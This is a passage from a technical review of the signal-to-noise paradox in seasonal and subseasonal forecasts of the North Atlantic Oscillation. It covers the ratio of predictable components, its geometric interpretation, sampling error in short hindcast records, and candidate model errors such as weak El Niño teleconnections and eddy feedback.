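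Yashas and colleagues also grouped each year's members by how close they came to the observed rainfall. The model-based limit was nearly the same for the best and worst groups, although their skill differed greatly. They take this as a sign that the limit is uninformative. But forecasters can identify the best members only after seeing what happened, and selecting them this way would improve even a perfect model's apparent skill.

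The same problem affects the alternative limit that Yashas and colleagues propose. They tried every combination of the best 40 members and found that some groups of five to ten had a correlation of about 0.76 with Indian monsoon rainfall, which they suggest is the highest skill the model could achieve. There are more than 800 million ways to choose ten members from forty, so some groups will match the observations closely by chance. The method also uses the observations to choose the groups, so 0.76 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for what was predictable in February. Yashas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could identify the best members in advance, and present the method as a diagnostic rather than a way to forecast.

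### Inherent uncertainty and ignorance

The search for a maximum assumes that some uncertainty would remain however much forecasters learned. Scientists call this uncertainty aleatory, and call uncertainty due to ignorance epistemic. The noise in a forecast may seem aleatory and the errors in the model epistemic.

The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009) that the category depends on the modeller's choices. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. A forecaster who knows only the state of the Atlantic might treat the effect of the stratospheric winds as inherent noise, while one who plans to add measurements of those winds would treat it as not yet known. This agrees with the argument from determinism that enough information would turn all the noise into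 signal.

They still consider the distinction useful because it shows which uncertainties are worth trying to reduce. It also affects how risk is calculated, because a single unknown can affect many events at once. If a model responds too weakly to El Niño by an unknown amount, its forecasts will tend to err in the same way every El Niño winter. A forecaster who treated those errors as independent noise would underestimate the chance of several bad forecasts in a row.

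The best reply to their view is that the modeller chooses what information to use but not how much it reveals. For some forecasts, even much better information would make little difference. Leutbecher and Palmer found that errors double in about two days. At that rate, if the initial errors were a thousand times smaller, they would take only about twenty days longer to reach the same size. The gain would probably be smaller than that, because very small errors tend to grow faster. The weather on a particular day in late January is therefore noise for anyone forecasting it in early November with instruments even remotely like today's.

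A modeller can also be wrong to call uncertainty irreducible. Smith and colleagues point out that earlier studies had interpreted the internal variability in projections of European winters as largely irreducible. If forecasts using only information available at the start can predict 20% of that variability in the long run, anyone who said that less than 20% was predictable from that information was wrong about the climate. The decadal hindcasts are evidence of such a mistake only to the extent that their skill did not come from chance or from eruptions after the start.

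## The signal-to-noise paradox and the assumption behind it

Over twenty winters, the GloSea5 ensemble mean had a correlation of 0.62 with the observed NAO. The same hindcasts imply a correlation of only about 0.14 between the ensemble mean and another run of the same model. Forecasters call this the signal-to-noise paradox, because the model seems to predict the real climate better than it predicts its own runs.

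### How forecasters found it

Bröcker and colleagues credit Kumar with noting the possibility in 2009, in a paper on how small samples affect measures of seasonal forecast skill. Kumar related the ensemble mean's expected correlation with observations to the ensemble's signal-to-noise ratio. A higher ratio implies a higher expected correlation, provided that the observations behave like another ensemble member.

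Five years later, Scaife and colleagues found that GloSea5 did not follow this relation. They divided the standard deviation of the ensemble mean by that of the individual members and got about 0.2. In a perfect system with a very large ensemble, this ratio equals the correlation with observations, so 0.2 was far too small for a correlation of 0.62. The individual members varied realistically, by about 8 hPa from winter to winter, but the variation they shared was too small. Scaife and colleagues called this "something of a puzzle", and noted that Mehta and colleagues had found something similar in 2000 with an atmosphere model that used observed ocean temperatures.

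They also checked whether the high correlation depended on a few winters or on a trend. It stayed at about 0.6 when they left out a strong, well-predicted winter such as 2009–10, and when they repeated the hindcast with a new version of the model's equations of motion. The predicted changes from one winter to the next had a correlation of 0.46 with the observed changes, so a slow trend could not explain most of the skill. Predicting that each winter would resemble the last gave a correlation of only 0.15.

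Eade, Smith and colleagues (2014) made a wider comparison in *Do seasonal to decadal climate predictions underestimate the predictability of the real world?* They used GloSea5 and several decadal forecasting systems, some with as few as three members per start date, and introduced the ratio of predictable components (RPC) to compare the models with observations. The predictable part was sometimes smaller in the models than in the observations, especially in seasonal forecasts of the NAO and forecasts of North Atlantic temperature and pressure several years ahead. Eade and colleagues concluded that each member contained too much noise.

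Researchers were using the word "paradox" by 2017, when the conference abstract *A Signal to Noise Paradox in Climate Predictions* appeared. When Scaife and Smith reviewed the evidence in 2018, it included seasonal and decadal forecasts and the response of climate models to large volcanic eruptions, according to Bröcker and colleagues.

### The ratio of predictable components

The RPC is the ensemble mean's correlation with the observations divided by its correlation with individual members:

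RPC = Corr(*m*, *y*) ÷ Corr(*m*, *x*).

The square of the ratio of predictable components (RPC) is the estimated predictable share of variance in the observations divided by the estimated predictable share in the model. For an infinite GloSea5 ensemble, those shares are 75% and 4%, which gives an RPC of about 4.3.

Researchers have calculated the RPC in several ways, and with small ensembles the results differ greatly. Eade and colleagues used the uncorrected correlation with observations as the numerator, and the standard deviation of the ensemble mean divided by that of a single member as the denominator. The noise left in the ensemble mean lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so this version gives too low a value. Hardiman, Dunstone and colleagues (2022), in *Missing eddy feedback may explain weak signal-to-noise ratios in climate predictions*, removed the leftover noise from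 the denominator only. Roberts removes it from both. The table shows all three versions, calculated from the simple estimates that Siegert and colleagues made for GloSea5.

| Where the correction for leftover noise applies | Correlation with observations | Correlation with a member | RPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.62 | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| Denominator only | 0.62 | 0.20 | 3.1 |
| Numerator and denominator | 0.87 | 0.20 | 4.3 |

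The ratio of 0.2 that Scaife and colleagues reported matches the corrected denominator. The ratio is very unlikely to be uncorrected, because without the correction, 24 members that shared no signal at all would also give a ratio of 1/√24, or about 0.20.

Roberts shows that the uncorrected RPC equals the fully corrected RPC multiplied by the fraction of the ensemble mean's variance that comes from the signal. For GloSea5, that fraction is about half. A perfect system with 24 members and an equally weak signal would therefore have an uncorrected RPC of about 0.5, not 1, so an uncorrected value slightly above 1 is further from perfect than it seems.

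The fully corrected RPC can also be interpreted without averaging, as one member's correlation with the observations divided by its correlation with another member. In GloSea5, a single run forecast the real winter poorly (a correlation of about 0.18) and another run even more poorly (about 0.04).

### Why a value above 1 looks absurd

A model shares all its own errors, so it ought to predict itself at least as well as it predicts the real climate. Behind this intuition is an argument with three premises:

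1. Each member is a possible version of the real winter, so the observation is exchangeable with the members.
2. If the observation is exchangeable with the members, the mean of the other members has the same correlation with the observation as with a member left out of the mean.
3. The ensemble mean has a higher correlation with the observations than with a left-out member.

These cannot all be true. The premise about a left-out member follows from the definition of exchangeability, because swapping that member with the observation leaves the joint distribution, and therefore any correlation, unchanged. The higher correlation with observations is a measurement, and in a short record it could be due to chance. If it is not due to chance, the observation is not exchangeable with the members.

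Constructing an ensemble does not make the observation exchangeable with the members. Bröcker and colleagues conclude that the finding is paradoxical only if one assumes this exchangeability without evidence.

The intuition about shared errors is wrong because the forecast is an average. If every member responds too weakly to El Niño, for example, the members share that error, but the mean of a large ensemble still follows El Niño closely. The mean can therefore correlate better with the observations, which respond more strongly to El Niño, than with individual members. Similarly, the average of many crackly recordings of a tune may resemble a clear performance more closely than it resembles any of the recordings.

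In the earlier example, where the observations and the members each had a total variance of 16, the mean of an infinite ensemble had a correlation of 0.5 with the observations and 0.25 with the members. The RPC was therefore 2, and the calculation contains no contradiction.

### A triangle of standard deviations

Bröcker and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a triangle, without assuming any particular statistical model. Its sides are the standard deviations of the ensemble mean, the observations and the forecast error, which is the observation minus the ensemble mean. All three have a long-term average of zero. The variance of the error is

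Var(*y* − *m*) = Var(*m*) + Var(*y*) − 2 × Corr(*m*, *y*) × √Var(*m*) × √Var(*y*).

This has the same form as the law of cosines, which gives the third side of a triangle from two sides and the angle between them:

*c*² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* cos(angle).

The correlation is therefore the cosine of the angle between the side for the ensemble mean and the side for the observations. It is high when the angle is small and falls to zero at a right angle.

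Replacing the observation with a member gives a second triangle, whose third side is the ensemble spread. The variances of the ensemble mean and the spread add up to the variance of a member, because the members' departures from their mean cancel in every winter, whether the mean is high or low. By Pythagoras' theorem, this triangle therefore always has a right angle between the sides for the mean and the spread.

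The observation is not included in that average, so its departures need not cancel. If the real NAO swings further than the ensemble mean predicts, as in the invented table of three winters, the error rises and falls with the forecast, and the angle between the sides for the mean and the error exceeds 90°. Anyone who expects an RPC of 1 is in effect assuming that this angle is also 90°.

### The calculation for SEAS5

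For ECMWF's SEAS5 system, with the observed variance set to 1, the ensemble mean had a variance of 0.065 and the error had a variance of 0.894. The sides of the triangle are the square roots, 0.255, 1 and 0.946. The law of cosines gives the correlation with observations:

(0.065 + 1 − 0.894) ÷ (2 × 0.255 × 1) = 0.335.

If the ensemble mean and its error were uncorrelated, the observed variance would be 0.065 + 0.894 = 0.959, but it is 1. The difference of 0.041 is twice the covariance between the two, which corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.09. The angle between their sides of the triangle is about 95°, so the triangle is nearly right-angled.

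If the ensemble mean and the error were at a right angle to each other and kept the same sizes, the correlation would be √(0.065/0.959) = 0.260. Dividing 0.335 by 0.260 gives an RPC of 1.29.

Most studies use the spread in place of the error. The SEAS5 spread was 0.734, so the ensemble mean's correlation with its own members was √(0.065/0.799) = 0.285, and the RPC was 0.335/0.285, or 1.18. This version describes how well the ensemble mean predicts the members, while the error-based version describes only the ensemble mean and the observations. The two versions agree if the spread matches the error, but Bröcker and colleagues warn that the spread-based version stops being useful if the spread and error are very different.

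The table also includes the other two ECMWF hindcasts, ASF and CSF, for the same winters. Bröcker and colleagues calculated the two versions of the RPC. The angles and the noise-corrected values follow from their figures.

| | SEAS5 | ASF | CSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between ensemble mean and error | 95° | 107° | 104° |
| RPC using the error | 1.29 | 1.74 | 1.72 |
| RPC using the spread | 1.18 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
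| RPC using the spread, corrected for leftover noise | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

For the winters of 1926–1954, the angle was slightly below 90° in both ASF and CSF, and their RPCs were about 0.6 to 0.7 before any correction for noise.

Forecasters often describe an ensemble with an RPC above 1 as underconfident, since it predicts the real climate better than the agreement among its members suggests. Strommen, MacRae and Christensen, in *Using reliability diagrams to interpret the 'signal-to-noise paradox' in seasonal forecasts*, object that other measures of confidence can conflict with this. A high RPC alone therefore does not show whether the members are too far apart. SEAS5, for example, had a spread smaller than its error, so it was overconfident by that measure. In GloSea5, the simple estimates imply a typical error of 7.0 hPa and a spread of 7.7 hPa, so that ensemble was underconfident by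 both measures.

### When the effect appears

The angle between the ensemble mean and the error exceeds 90° when the two are positively correlated. Their covariance is Cov(*m*, *y*) − Var(*m*), which is positive if

Corr(*m*, *y*) > √(Var(*m*) ÷ Var(*y*)).

The RPC based on the error is then always above 1. If the ensemble mean has a tenth of the observed variance, any correlation above √0.1, or 0.316, is enough to put this RPC above 1. If it has a fifth, the threshold is 0.447. Bröcker and colleagues examined eight combinations of hindcast, period and observational record, and in seven of them the ensemble mean had less than a tenth of the observed variance. For SEAS5 the threshold was 0.255, below the actual correlation of 0.335.

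The same condition is equivalent to a slope greater than 1 for a line fitted to the observations against the ensemble mean. For SEAS5 the slope is 0.335/0.255, or 1.3, so when the ensemble mean was one unit above average, the observed NAO index tended to be about 1.3 units above average. Weisheimer and colleagues suggest this slope as an alternative to the RPC because it directly compares the signal in the observations with the signal in the forecast.

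A ratio above 1 can also have the opposite cause, an ensemble mean that varies far too much. With a correlation of 0.9, for example, the RPC based on the error exceeds 1 if the ensemble mean varies more than about 1.45 times as much as the observations. This can happen only when the correlation is above 0.71, so it does not affect most seasonal forecasts of the NAO.

When correlations are low, a small mismatch between the variance of the members and that of the observations has a large effect on the RPC. Suppose that the correlation is 0.335, the triangle is right-angled (the ensemble mean is uncorrelated with its error) and the spread equals the error. If the observed variance were 5% larger, with the ensemble mean and the error still the same size, the RPC would rise from 1 to about 1.19. The extra variance can come only from covariance between the ensemble mean and its error, and a little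 covariance matters when the ensemble mean is small. Members can therefore have almost the same variance as the observations and still produce a high RPC. For the same reason, chance can easily push the RPC above or below 1 in a record of thirty winters.

Bröcker and colleagues conclude that an RPC above 1 "should, in fact, be expected" in typical seasonal systems, because both the correlation and the forecast signal are small. This holds for the systems they studied, but small values alone do not raise the RPC above 1. In a perfect system with a very large ensemble, the ensemble mean's share of the observed variance equals the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.316 would give an ensemble mean with a tenth of the observed variance and an RPC of 1. The RPC exceeds 1 only when the ensemble mean varies too little for the correlation it achieves. The triangle shows what follows from such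 an imbalance but not why climate models should have it.

### The physical problem that remains

A model whose predicted swings are too small is still flawed, even if the statistics contain no contradiction. Hardiman and colleagues describe the paradox as evidence of "a serious and currently unresolved model error". *A statistical perspective on the signal-to-noise paradox* treats the finding as a lack of reliability and calls the search for its causes extremely important, so the statistical and physical accounts are compatible.

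A forecaster can correct the size of the swings without finding the cause. Multiplying the GloSea5 ensemble mean by about 2.2 would make the triangle right-angled and, according to the simple estimates, reduce the typical error from 7.0 to 6.4 hPa. For SEAS5, the same correction would reduce the error variance only from 0.894 to 0.888. The correction leaves the correlation unchanged, and a forecaster still needs a large ensemble to separate the model's weak signal from the noise.

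Scaife and colleagues looked for the weakness in the model's response to four factors: El Niño, the heat content of the North Atlantic, sea ice in the Kara Sea north of Russia, and the winds of the tropical stratosphere. They compared winters that followed high and low November values of each factor. The correlation between the predicted and observed pressure maps was 0.83 for El Niño, 0.45 for the stratospheric winds, 0.44 for sea ice and only 0.14 for the Atlantic. In many of these cases, the forecast pattern was similar in shape to the observed one but weaker.

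This supports a physical explanation, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Each observed pattern contrasted two groups of only six or seven winters, so it contained a lot of noise, which makes a pattern look stronger. The forecast patterns contained much less noise because they averaged 24 runs for each of those winters.

The RPC alone also can't be used to tell whether the members have too little signal or too much noise. In the 132-member Met Office ensemble that Comer used, the signal had a standard deviation of 2.5 hPa and the noise 7.5 hPa, so the mean of an infinite ensemble would have a correlation of 0.31 with a member. The estimated correlation with observations was 0.46. Either increasing the signal to 3.9 hPa or cutting the noise to 4.9 hPa would raise the correlation with a member to 0.46.

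A stronger signal would raise the members' total variation from 7.9 hPa to 8.5 hPa, which is consistent with the observations. Less noise would lower it to 5.5 hPa, far less than the real NAO varies. Comer therefore concludes that the signal must increase and that there is no need to reduce the noise as well, whereas Eade and colleagues emphasize excessive noise. The size of the correction is uncertain, however, because the gap disappeared in about a fifth of the sets of winters that Comer drew at random from the record.

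A forecasting system can have the same physical fault without showing the paradox. According to *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox for Interannual Surface Atmospheric Temperature Predictions*, the paradox is always a sign of unreliable forecasts, but with more model error it appears only if the model's signal-to-noise ratio is even smaller. In the example with total variances of 16, suppose the members still respond half as strongly as they should but also share an error with a variance of 3, and their noise variance is reduced from 15 to 12 to keep the total at 16. The shared error lowers the ensemble mean's correlation with the observations from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises its correlation with a member from 0.25 to 0.5. The RPC drops from 2 to 0.5, although the response to the real signal is as weak as before and the forecasts are worse.

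## How far the paradox reflects model error and how far small samples

A high ratio of predictable components (RPC) may mean that a model responds too weakly to El Niño or some other influence. It may also arise by chance, because hindcasts usually cover only twenty to forty winters, and even a perfect forecasting system can look badly underconfident over so few winters.

### A ratio of two weak correlations

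Roberts and Vitart (2025), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, measured how often sampling error alone produces a high ratio of predictable components (RPC). They simulated a perfectly reliable 100-member ensemble by drawing the observations and the members from the same distribution. With a true correlation of 0.2, the RPC exceeded 1.5 in 30–35% of trials with 30 cases and in about 5% of trials with 300 cases.

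A rough calculation explains these figures. If the true correlation between the ensemble mean and the observations is 0.2, thirty cases will give a sample correlation between about −0.17 and 0.52 in 95% of trials. The ensemble mean's correlation with its members varies much less, because each case has a hundred members but only one observation. An RPC above 1.5 therefore requires a sample correlation of only about 0.3, well within that range. If the true correlation is 0.5, the probability of an RPC above 1.5 falls to about 2%. Above 0.7, an RPC of 1.5 is impossible in a reliable system with a large enough sample, because the correlation with the observations would have to exceed 1. A high RPC is therefore most likely to arise by chance for weakly predictable quantities such as the winter NAO.

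The same approximation gives a rough test of the published results. If GloSea5 were a perfect system with the weak signal it appears to have, its ensemble mean would have a true correlation of about 0.14 with the observed NAO. The chance of getting the published 0.62 or more over twenty winters would be about 1%. For SEAS5 the true correlation would be about 0.15, and the chance of getting the published 0.335 or more over 29 winters would be about one in six. Luck could easily explain the SEAS5 result, but not the GloSea5 one. The 1% is somewhat too low, though, because GloSea5 attracted attention for its unusually high skill. The more systems and periods forecasters examine, the more likely they are to find one whose correlation is far above its true value.

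Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty of an RPC by resampling the record, drawing start dates at random with repeats and recalculating the ratio many times. In their simulations, Roberts and Vitart found that the resulting 95% intervals wrongly rejected a perfect system more than 5% of the time, especially with fewer than 50 cases. They recommend a second check, in which ensemble members stand in for the observations, to show how much the RPC varies when the model is predicting itself.

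With small ensembles, by contrast, the usual formulas underestimate the RPC. The table applies Roberts's formula for this bias to a perfect system in which an infinite ensemble would have a correlation of 0.2. The correct RPC is 1 in every row.

| Members | Formula of Eade and colleagues | Formula of Hardiman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
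| 100 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

This bias lowers the ratios and so hides the paradox, which means it cannot explain why so many studies have found values above 1. Correcting it raises the published ratios but also increases the effect of chance on them.

A smaller bias has the opposite effect and makes the ratio too high. It arises when a researcher correlates the observations with the mean of all the members, but each member with the mean of the others, because the mean of all the members contains slightly less noise. In the table's example with ten members, the ratio is about 4% too high.

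### ECMWF forecasts for the following weeks

Roberts and Vitart also examined real forecasts from ECMWF. These had 100 members, lasted 46 days and started on the first of February, May, August and November from 2001 to 2020, which gives 80 start dates.

The ensemble mean's correlation with the observed daily NAO rose from about 0.40 on day 20 to 0.46 on day 30, while its correlation with the members fell from 0.38 to 0.27, as expected at longer lead times. The rise was probably chance, since the real NAO has no obvious reason to become more predictable at longer range. But the RPC was above 1 on every day after day 15, and when members were used in place of the observations, it stayed above 1 throughout that period in only about 2% of trials.

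Averaging the forecasts over days 16 to 45 removes much of the daily noise. With this averaging, the RPC for winter start dates was about 1.5 (95% intervals of about 1.1 to 1.9). The ensemble mean's swings would need to be about 1.8 times as large to match the observations (interval 1.0 to 2.9). When ensemble members replaced the observations, RPCs this high occurred in roughly 3% to 8% of trials, so the winter result is only marginally significant. Summer forecasts showed no clear problem.

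It also disappeared in a longer record. Roberts and Vitart had a second set of hindcasts from the same version of the model, with ten members and a coarser grid of about 50 km. These started four times a month from 1959 to 2023, for a total of 3,120 dates. The RPC was close to 1 for daily forecasts at every range, and for monthly averages in both winter and summer. Monthly averages that start a week apart overlap, so the number of independent cases is closer to 780, still almost ten times as many as in the first set.

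The coarser grid is unlikely to be the reason, because the two sets had similar skill on the 80 start dates they shared. If the model had a constant fault, a longer record should have made it clearer. Either the high RPC for 2001–2020 was largely luck, or the relationship between the model and the real climate changed. Neither explanation necessarily applies to seasonal forecasts, which average over three months and depend less on the initial state of the atmosphere.

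### Statistics that cannot all be right

Roberts and Vitart propose another way to recognise sampling error, which is to check whether the spread exceeds the error by more than is possible in the long run. That limit depends on the ensemble mean's correlation with the observations. Suppose the members vary as much as the observations do. A large spread then leaves little variance for the ensemble mean, and a mean that hardly varies can explain little of the observed variation, so the error is large too. With a correlation of 0.46, the spread can be at most 6.1% larger than the error.

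Statistics estimated from a short record can violate this limit. Roberts and Vitart call a combination that does so "statistically paradoxical", because no ensemble could have all of those statistics as its long-run values. They found such combinations for the daily NAO on days 23 to 39 and 41 to 46, which included all the days when the two correlations clearly diverged. They conclude that sampling error had distorted at least one of the statistics, so the high RPCs could not be taken at face value.

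The conclusion is right, but the distortion need not come from having too few start dates. Within any set of hindcasts, the uncorrected variances, correlation and error obey the same triangle rule, so they are always consistent. Roberts and Vitart adjust the ratio of spread to error for ensemble size, but not the correlation. If the total variances are equal, their correlations for day 30 imply a spread 6.8% larger than the error, which is over the limit. Removing the noise left in the 100-member mean would raise the correlation from 0.46 to about 0.49 and the limit to 6.9%, which would resolve the conflict. A 100-member ensemble could therefore fail this test even with unlimited start dates. The 3,120 start dates thus provide much better evidence that chance or a change over time was involved.

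### Decades and single winters

Results from seasonal hindcasts that go back to 1900 also differ between periods. *How confident are predictability estimates of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation?* (Weisheimer, Decremer and colleagues, 2019) used 51 members of ASF, the ECMWF hindcast run with observed ocean temperatures, for the 110 winters from 1900 to 2009. In recent decades, the correlation over Greenland and parts of the Arctic was higher than the model's signal-to-noise ratio implied. Skill changed sharply in the middle decades of the century, when the members over the same regions were much too close together. Over all 110 winters, the spread matched the error.

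Bröcker and colleagues found a similar contrast for the NAO. In ASF and the related CSF hindcast, the RPC was at least 1.6 for 1981–2009 but about 0.67 and 0.62 for 1926–1954, when the models appeared to overestimate how predictable the NAO was.

The RPC varies this much because it follows the ensemble mean's skill. The mean's correlation with the members depends only on the model and is fairly steady, so the RPC falls when skill falls. Poor observations don't obviously explain the mid-century drop, since skill was higher in the early twentieth century, when observations were sparser.

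A constant fault in the model should have raised the RPC in both periods. Weisheimer and colleagues therefore say in their workshop report that any physical explanation should also account for the absence of the paradox in earlier decades. An explanation could do this if the influence that the models respond to too weakly was weaker then. But they also note that the long hindcasts were so uncertain that the RPC for the NAO was not reliably above 1 in any period.

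According to ECMWF, the relation between error and spread was much more stable than the RPC throughout the century and showed no sign of underconfidence in any period. This is weaker evidence against the paradox than it seems, because a weak signal has little effect on the error. If the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the RPC drops by two thirds, but the typical error of a well-scaled forecast rises by only about 4%. Spread and error can therefore match well even when the signal is much too small.

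A few winters also strongly influence the result, because winters with large predicted and observed anomalies dominate the covariance. Weisheimer and colleagues report that most winters in the long hindcasts contributed very little to the paradox. Of the five that contributed most, four had a negative NAO and the fifth had the strongest positive NAO of the twentieth century.

Scaife and colleagues found that GloSea5's correlation stayed at about 0.6 without the winter of 2009–10. The result therefore does not depend on that one winter, but it could still depend on three or four. Those winters would not necessarily be flukes. If El Niño provides most of the predictable signal, most of the evidence should come from a few strong events.

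### Scoring the whole forecast

The RPC uses only the ensemble mean and the variances. Bröcker and Bach looked for an alternative that uses the whole forecast distribution. They started from scoring rules, which assign a numerical score to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. One of these, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), penalises a forecast for placing probability far from the outcome.

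Their measure is the ratio of two scores, each relative to a forecast of the long-term climate. The numerator is the score the ensemble could get against real outcomes after the best possible statistical correction. The denominator is the score it would get if the outcome were another of its own members. Like the RPC in the paradox, the ratio exceeds 1 when the forecast contains more information about the real climate than the ensemble implies.

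In artificial data with 25 members, 100 cases and a true RPC of 1.52, this measure and the RPC both detected the problem. The results for the winter NAO in SEAS5, from 1981 to 2009, were less clear:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RPC | 1.29 | −0.07 to 2.20 |
| Ratio based on the CRPS | 1.02 | 0.97 to 1.20 |
| Ratio based on a score for yes-or-no events | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.23 |

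All three intervals include 1. Bröcker and Bach find no evidence in these data of an anomalous signal-to-noise ratio. They add that the narrow interval for the CRPS is much clearer evidence that the real NAO is about as predictable as the ensemble members.

This last step is doubtful, because the RPC and the CRPS ratio are on very different scales. When correlations are low, all forecasts score almost as badly as the long-term climate, so a ratio of scores stays close to 1 whatever the RPC. With the variances of SEAS5 and roughly normal distributions, an RPC of 1.29 corresponds to a CRPS ratio of only about 1.03. The upper end of the interval, 1.20, would mean that the real NAO swings about two and a half times as far as the ensemble mean predicts. The data are therefore consistent both with no paradox and with a severe one. Bröcker and Bach themselves warn that a low variance does not make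 a measure better at telling the two apart.

### A model that predicts itself

If the paradox always came from model error, it should vanish when a model predicts its own climate. Donat, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested this with decadal forecasts in *A perfect-model perspective on the signal-to-noise paradox*. They treated one long simulation as the real climate and used the same model to forecast it, starting from the simulation's own states. This ruled out errors in the model and in the starting conditions. The forecasts were highly skilful for surface temperature and pressure, but they still predicted the long simulation better than they predicted their own ensemble members.

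Donat and colleagues trace this to how researchers join forecasts into a time series. The long simulation is continuous, so each year develops from the one before. A series for "member 1" combines pieces of separate forecasts. Member 1 of the forecast that starts in 1990 has no connection to member 1 of the forecast that starts in 1991, so joining them breaks the resemblance between successive years.

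This could raise the RPC, for example, when forecasts from several start dates are averaged. Suppose the ocean in the long simulation becomes warm by chance. The next forecast starts from that warm ocean, so its ensemble mean includes the warmth. If one member's ocean becomes warm by chance, no later forecast starts from it. An average over successive forecasts can therefore follow chance changes in the long simulation, but not those in individual members.

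This could affect the decadal forecasts of Smith and colleagues, which had an RPC of 11, because the team averaged each forecast with the three before it. The explanation is much weaker for the seasonal NAO. Successive winters resemble each other only slightly, so joining separate forecasts removes little of that resemblance.

### Weak responses to El Niño

The best-documented model error is a weak teleconnection, or long-distance link, between the tropics and the North Atlantic. In O'Reilly's comparison of 16 seasonal systems, nearly all had an RPC above 1 for the East Atlantic pattern in early winter. Among the systems with significant skill, those with a weaker response to El Niño had a higher RPC (r = −0.76).

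In a simple statistical model, the ratio of predictable components (RPC) is approximately the strength of the real response divided by that of the members' response. With an observed correlation of 0.57 and a member's correlation of 0.25, the RPC would be about 2.3. In this model, the fault is too little signal, because a weaker response leaves the members with less in common.

The short record exaggerates the size of the paradox. Over 1950–2020 the observed correlation was 0.44, which would lower the RPC in this example to about 1.8. All 16 systems were tested against the same 24 winters of observations, so any luck in those winters raised all their RPCs together. But every system responded more weakly than the real climate did over the 71 winters. That comparison doesn't rely on the RPC, so it is some of the strongest evidence for model error.

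Weisheimer and colleagues list other studies in which the response is too weak even with observed ocean temperatures, so errors in the predicted ocean cannot be the whole cause. They also describe a similarly weak response to the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator that recurs roughly every two years. When researchers strengthened that response in the output of seasonal forecasts, the signal grew and the paradox disappeared. A weak response could therefore account for the paradox, though correcting any other part of the signal might have had the same effect.

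A weak teleconnection does not always produce a high RPC. Roberts and Vitart examined the response to the Madden–Julian oscillation, a region of heavy tropical rain that moves slowly eastwards. The modelled response differed most from observations in the Pacific–North American pattern, yet the RPC for that pattern was about 1. A statistical correction that brought the NAO's RPC to 1 hardly changed the response to the tropics. Their estimates of the observed response were very uncertain, but the result is a reason for caution in using the RPC to measure teleconnection errors.

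### Storms and persistent weather patterns

Another explanation is that models respond too weakly to a signal once it reaches the Atlantic. Travelling storms (transient eddies) carry momentum into the jet stream. When the jet shifts north, the storms shift with it and help to keep it there. If this eddy feedback is too weak in a model, the jet returns to normal too soon and its average position over the season shifts less than it should.

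Hardiman and colleagues found that the RPC for the winter NAO and the related Arctic Oscillation varied across forecasting systems with the strength of their eddy feedback. O'Reilly repeated the comparison for the East Atlantic pattern in early winter and found almost no relationship (r = −0.22). The systems' feedback was also close to the value in the longer observational record. Both studies measured the feedback with a single number, which is very uncertain and is averaged around the whole globe, so it may miss errors specific to the Atlantic. O'Reilly also found that the simulated jet is too rarely at northern latitudes, and he notes that this could also result from eddy feedback that is too weak.

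A feedback that sustains every shift of the jet should strengthen random shifts as well as predictable ones. Weak feedback alone would then reduce the noise as well as the signal, although supporters of this explanation usually describe the fault as too little signal. To lower the ratio of signal to noise, a model would also need another source of noise, or a feedback that is weak mainly for the shifts that El Niño and similar influences cause.

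*Signal and noise in regime systems* offers a related explanation based on circulation regimes. Weisheimer and colleagues compare a regime to a hollow in which a ball tends to settle. In the models, the hollows are in roughly the right places but are too shallow and too broad. The ball wanders more within each hollow and escapes sooner, so the simulated patterns are blurred and short-lived.

In the regime account the problem is too much noise, but "signal" and "noise" have different meanings there than in the RPC. The signal is the centre of a regime and the noise is its width, whereas in the RPC the noise is the scatter of the members' seasonal averages about the ensemble mean. A model could have regimes that are too broad and still have the right amount of scatter in its seasonal averages, so too much noise in the regime account is compatible with too little signal in the NAO statistics.

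Forecasts a few weeks ahead may show the model error developing. In *Development of the signal-to-noise paradox in subseasonal forecasting models*, Garfinkel, Knight and colleagues (2024) found no paradox in the first two weeks, but a clear one in the North Atlantic after that. The models' large-scale patterns around the Arctic decayed too quickly. The researchers identify three possible causes: signals in the polar stratosphere that fade too soon, a link from the stratosphere to the surface that is too weak in some models, and weak eddy feedback. The first two reduce the signal directly.

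In the Southern Hemisphere, by contrast, the patterns lasted about as long as they should, eddy feedback was if anything too strong, and the paradox was much weaker. This contrast is expected if the faults caused the paradox and is unlikely to arise by chance. However, Roberts and Vitart object that the study used small ensembles and gave no uncertainty estimates for its signal-to-noise measures. Their own long ECMWF record showed no paradox at the same range. Perhaps the ECMWF model lacks these faults, or a longer record would weaken the result for the other models too.

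### Runs without observed starting conditions

Errors in the starting conditions could also weaken a signal. *Signal-to-noise errors in free-running atmospheric simulations* (Cottrell, Screen and Scaife, 2024) avoided them by using atmosphere models that did not start from the observed state, with ocean temperatures free of model biases. The RPC still exceeded 1 over many regions outside the tropics and for four large-scale indices, including the NAO. Cottrell and colleagues conclude that the error comes from the simulated atmosphere or from how it interacts with the ocean.

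The experiment pooled several models, which can raise the RPC even if no single model responds too weakly, and it used the same recent decades of observations as most other studies. It is therefore good evidence that a high RPC can occur without faulty starting conditions, but weaker evidence that each model has a fault.

Finer grids may not solve the problem. Weisheimer and colleagues suggest that coarse grids may cause several of the proposed errors, since eddy feedback depends on resolution. But in the runs that Cottrell and colleagues compared, finer grids raised the correlation with observations without enlarging the signal, so the RPC went up. Much finer grids than they tested might still help, as might a better ocean model. In *Does insufficient oceanic resolution contribute to the signal to noise problem*, Sinha, Blaker and colleagues (2026) are investigating whether overly coarse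 ocean models contribute to the problem in seasonal forecasts.

### Weighing chance against model error

The number of studies makes the evidence for the paradox look stronger than it is. GloSea5, SEAS5, the seven systems of Baker and colleagues and the 16 systems of O'Reilly are separate models, but their hindcasts cover largely the same winters. If the real NAO happened to follow El Niño and other influences unusually closely in those decades, every skilful system would have a high RPC. Adding models or ensemble members cannot remove this chance effect, because it is in the observations.

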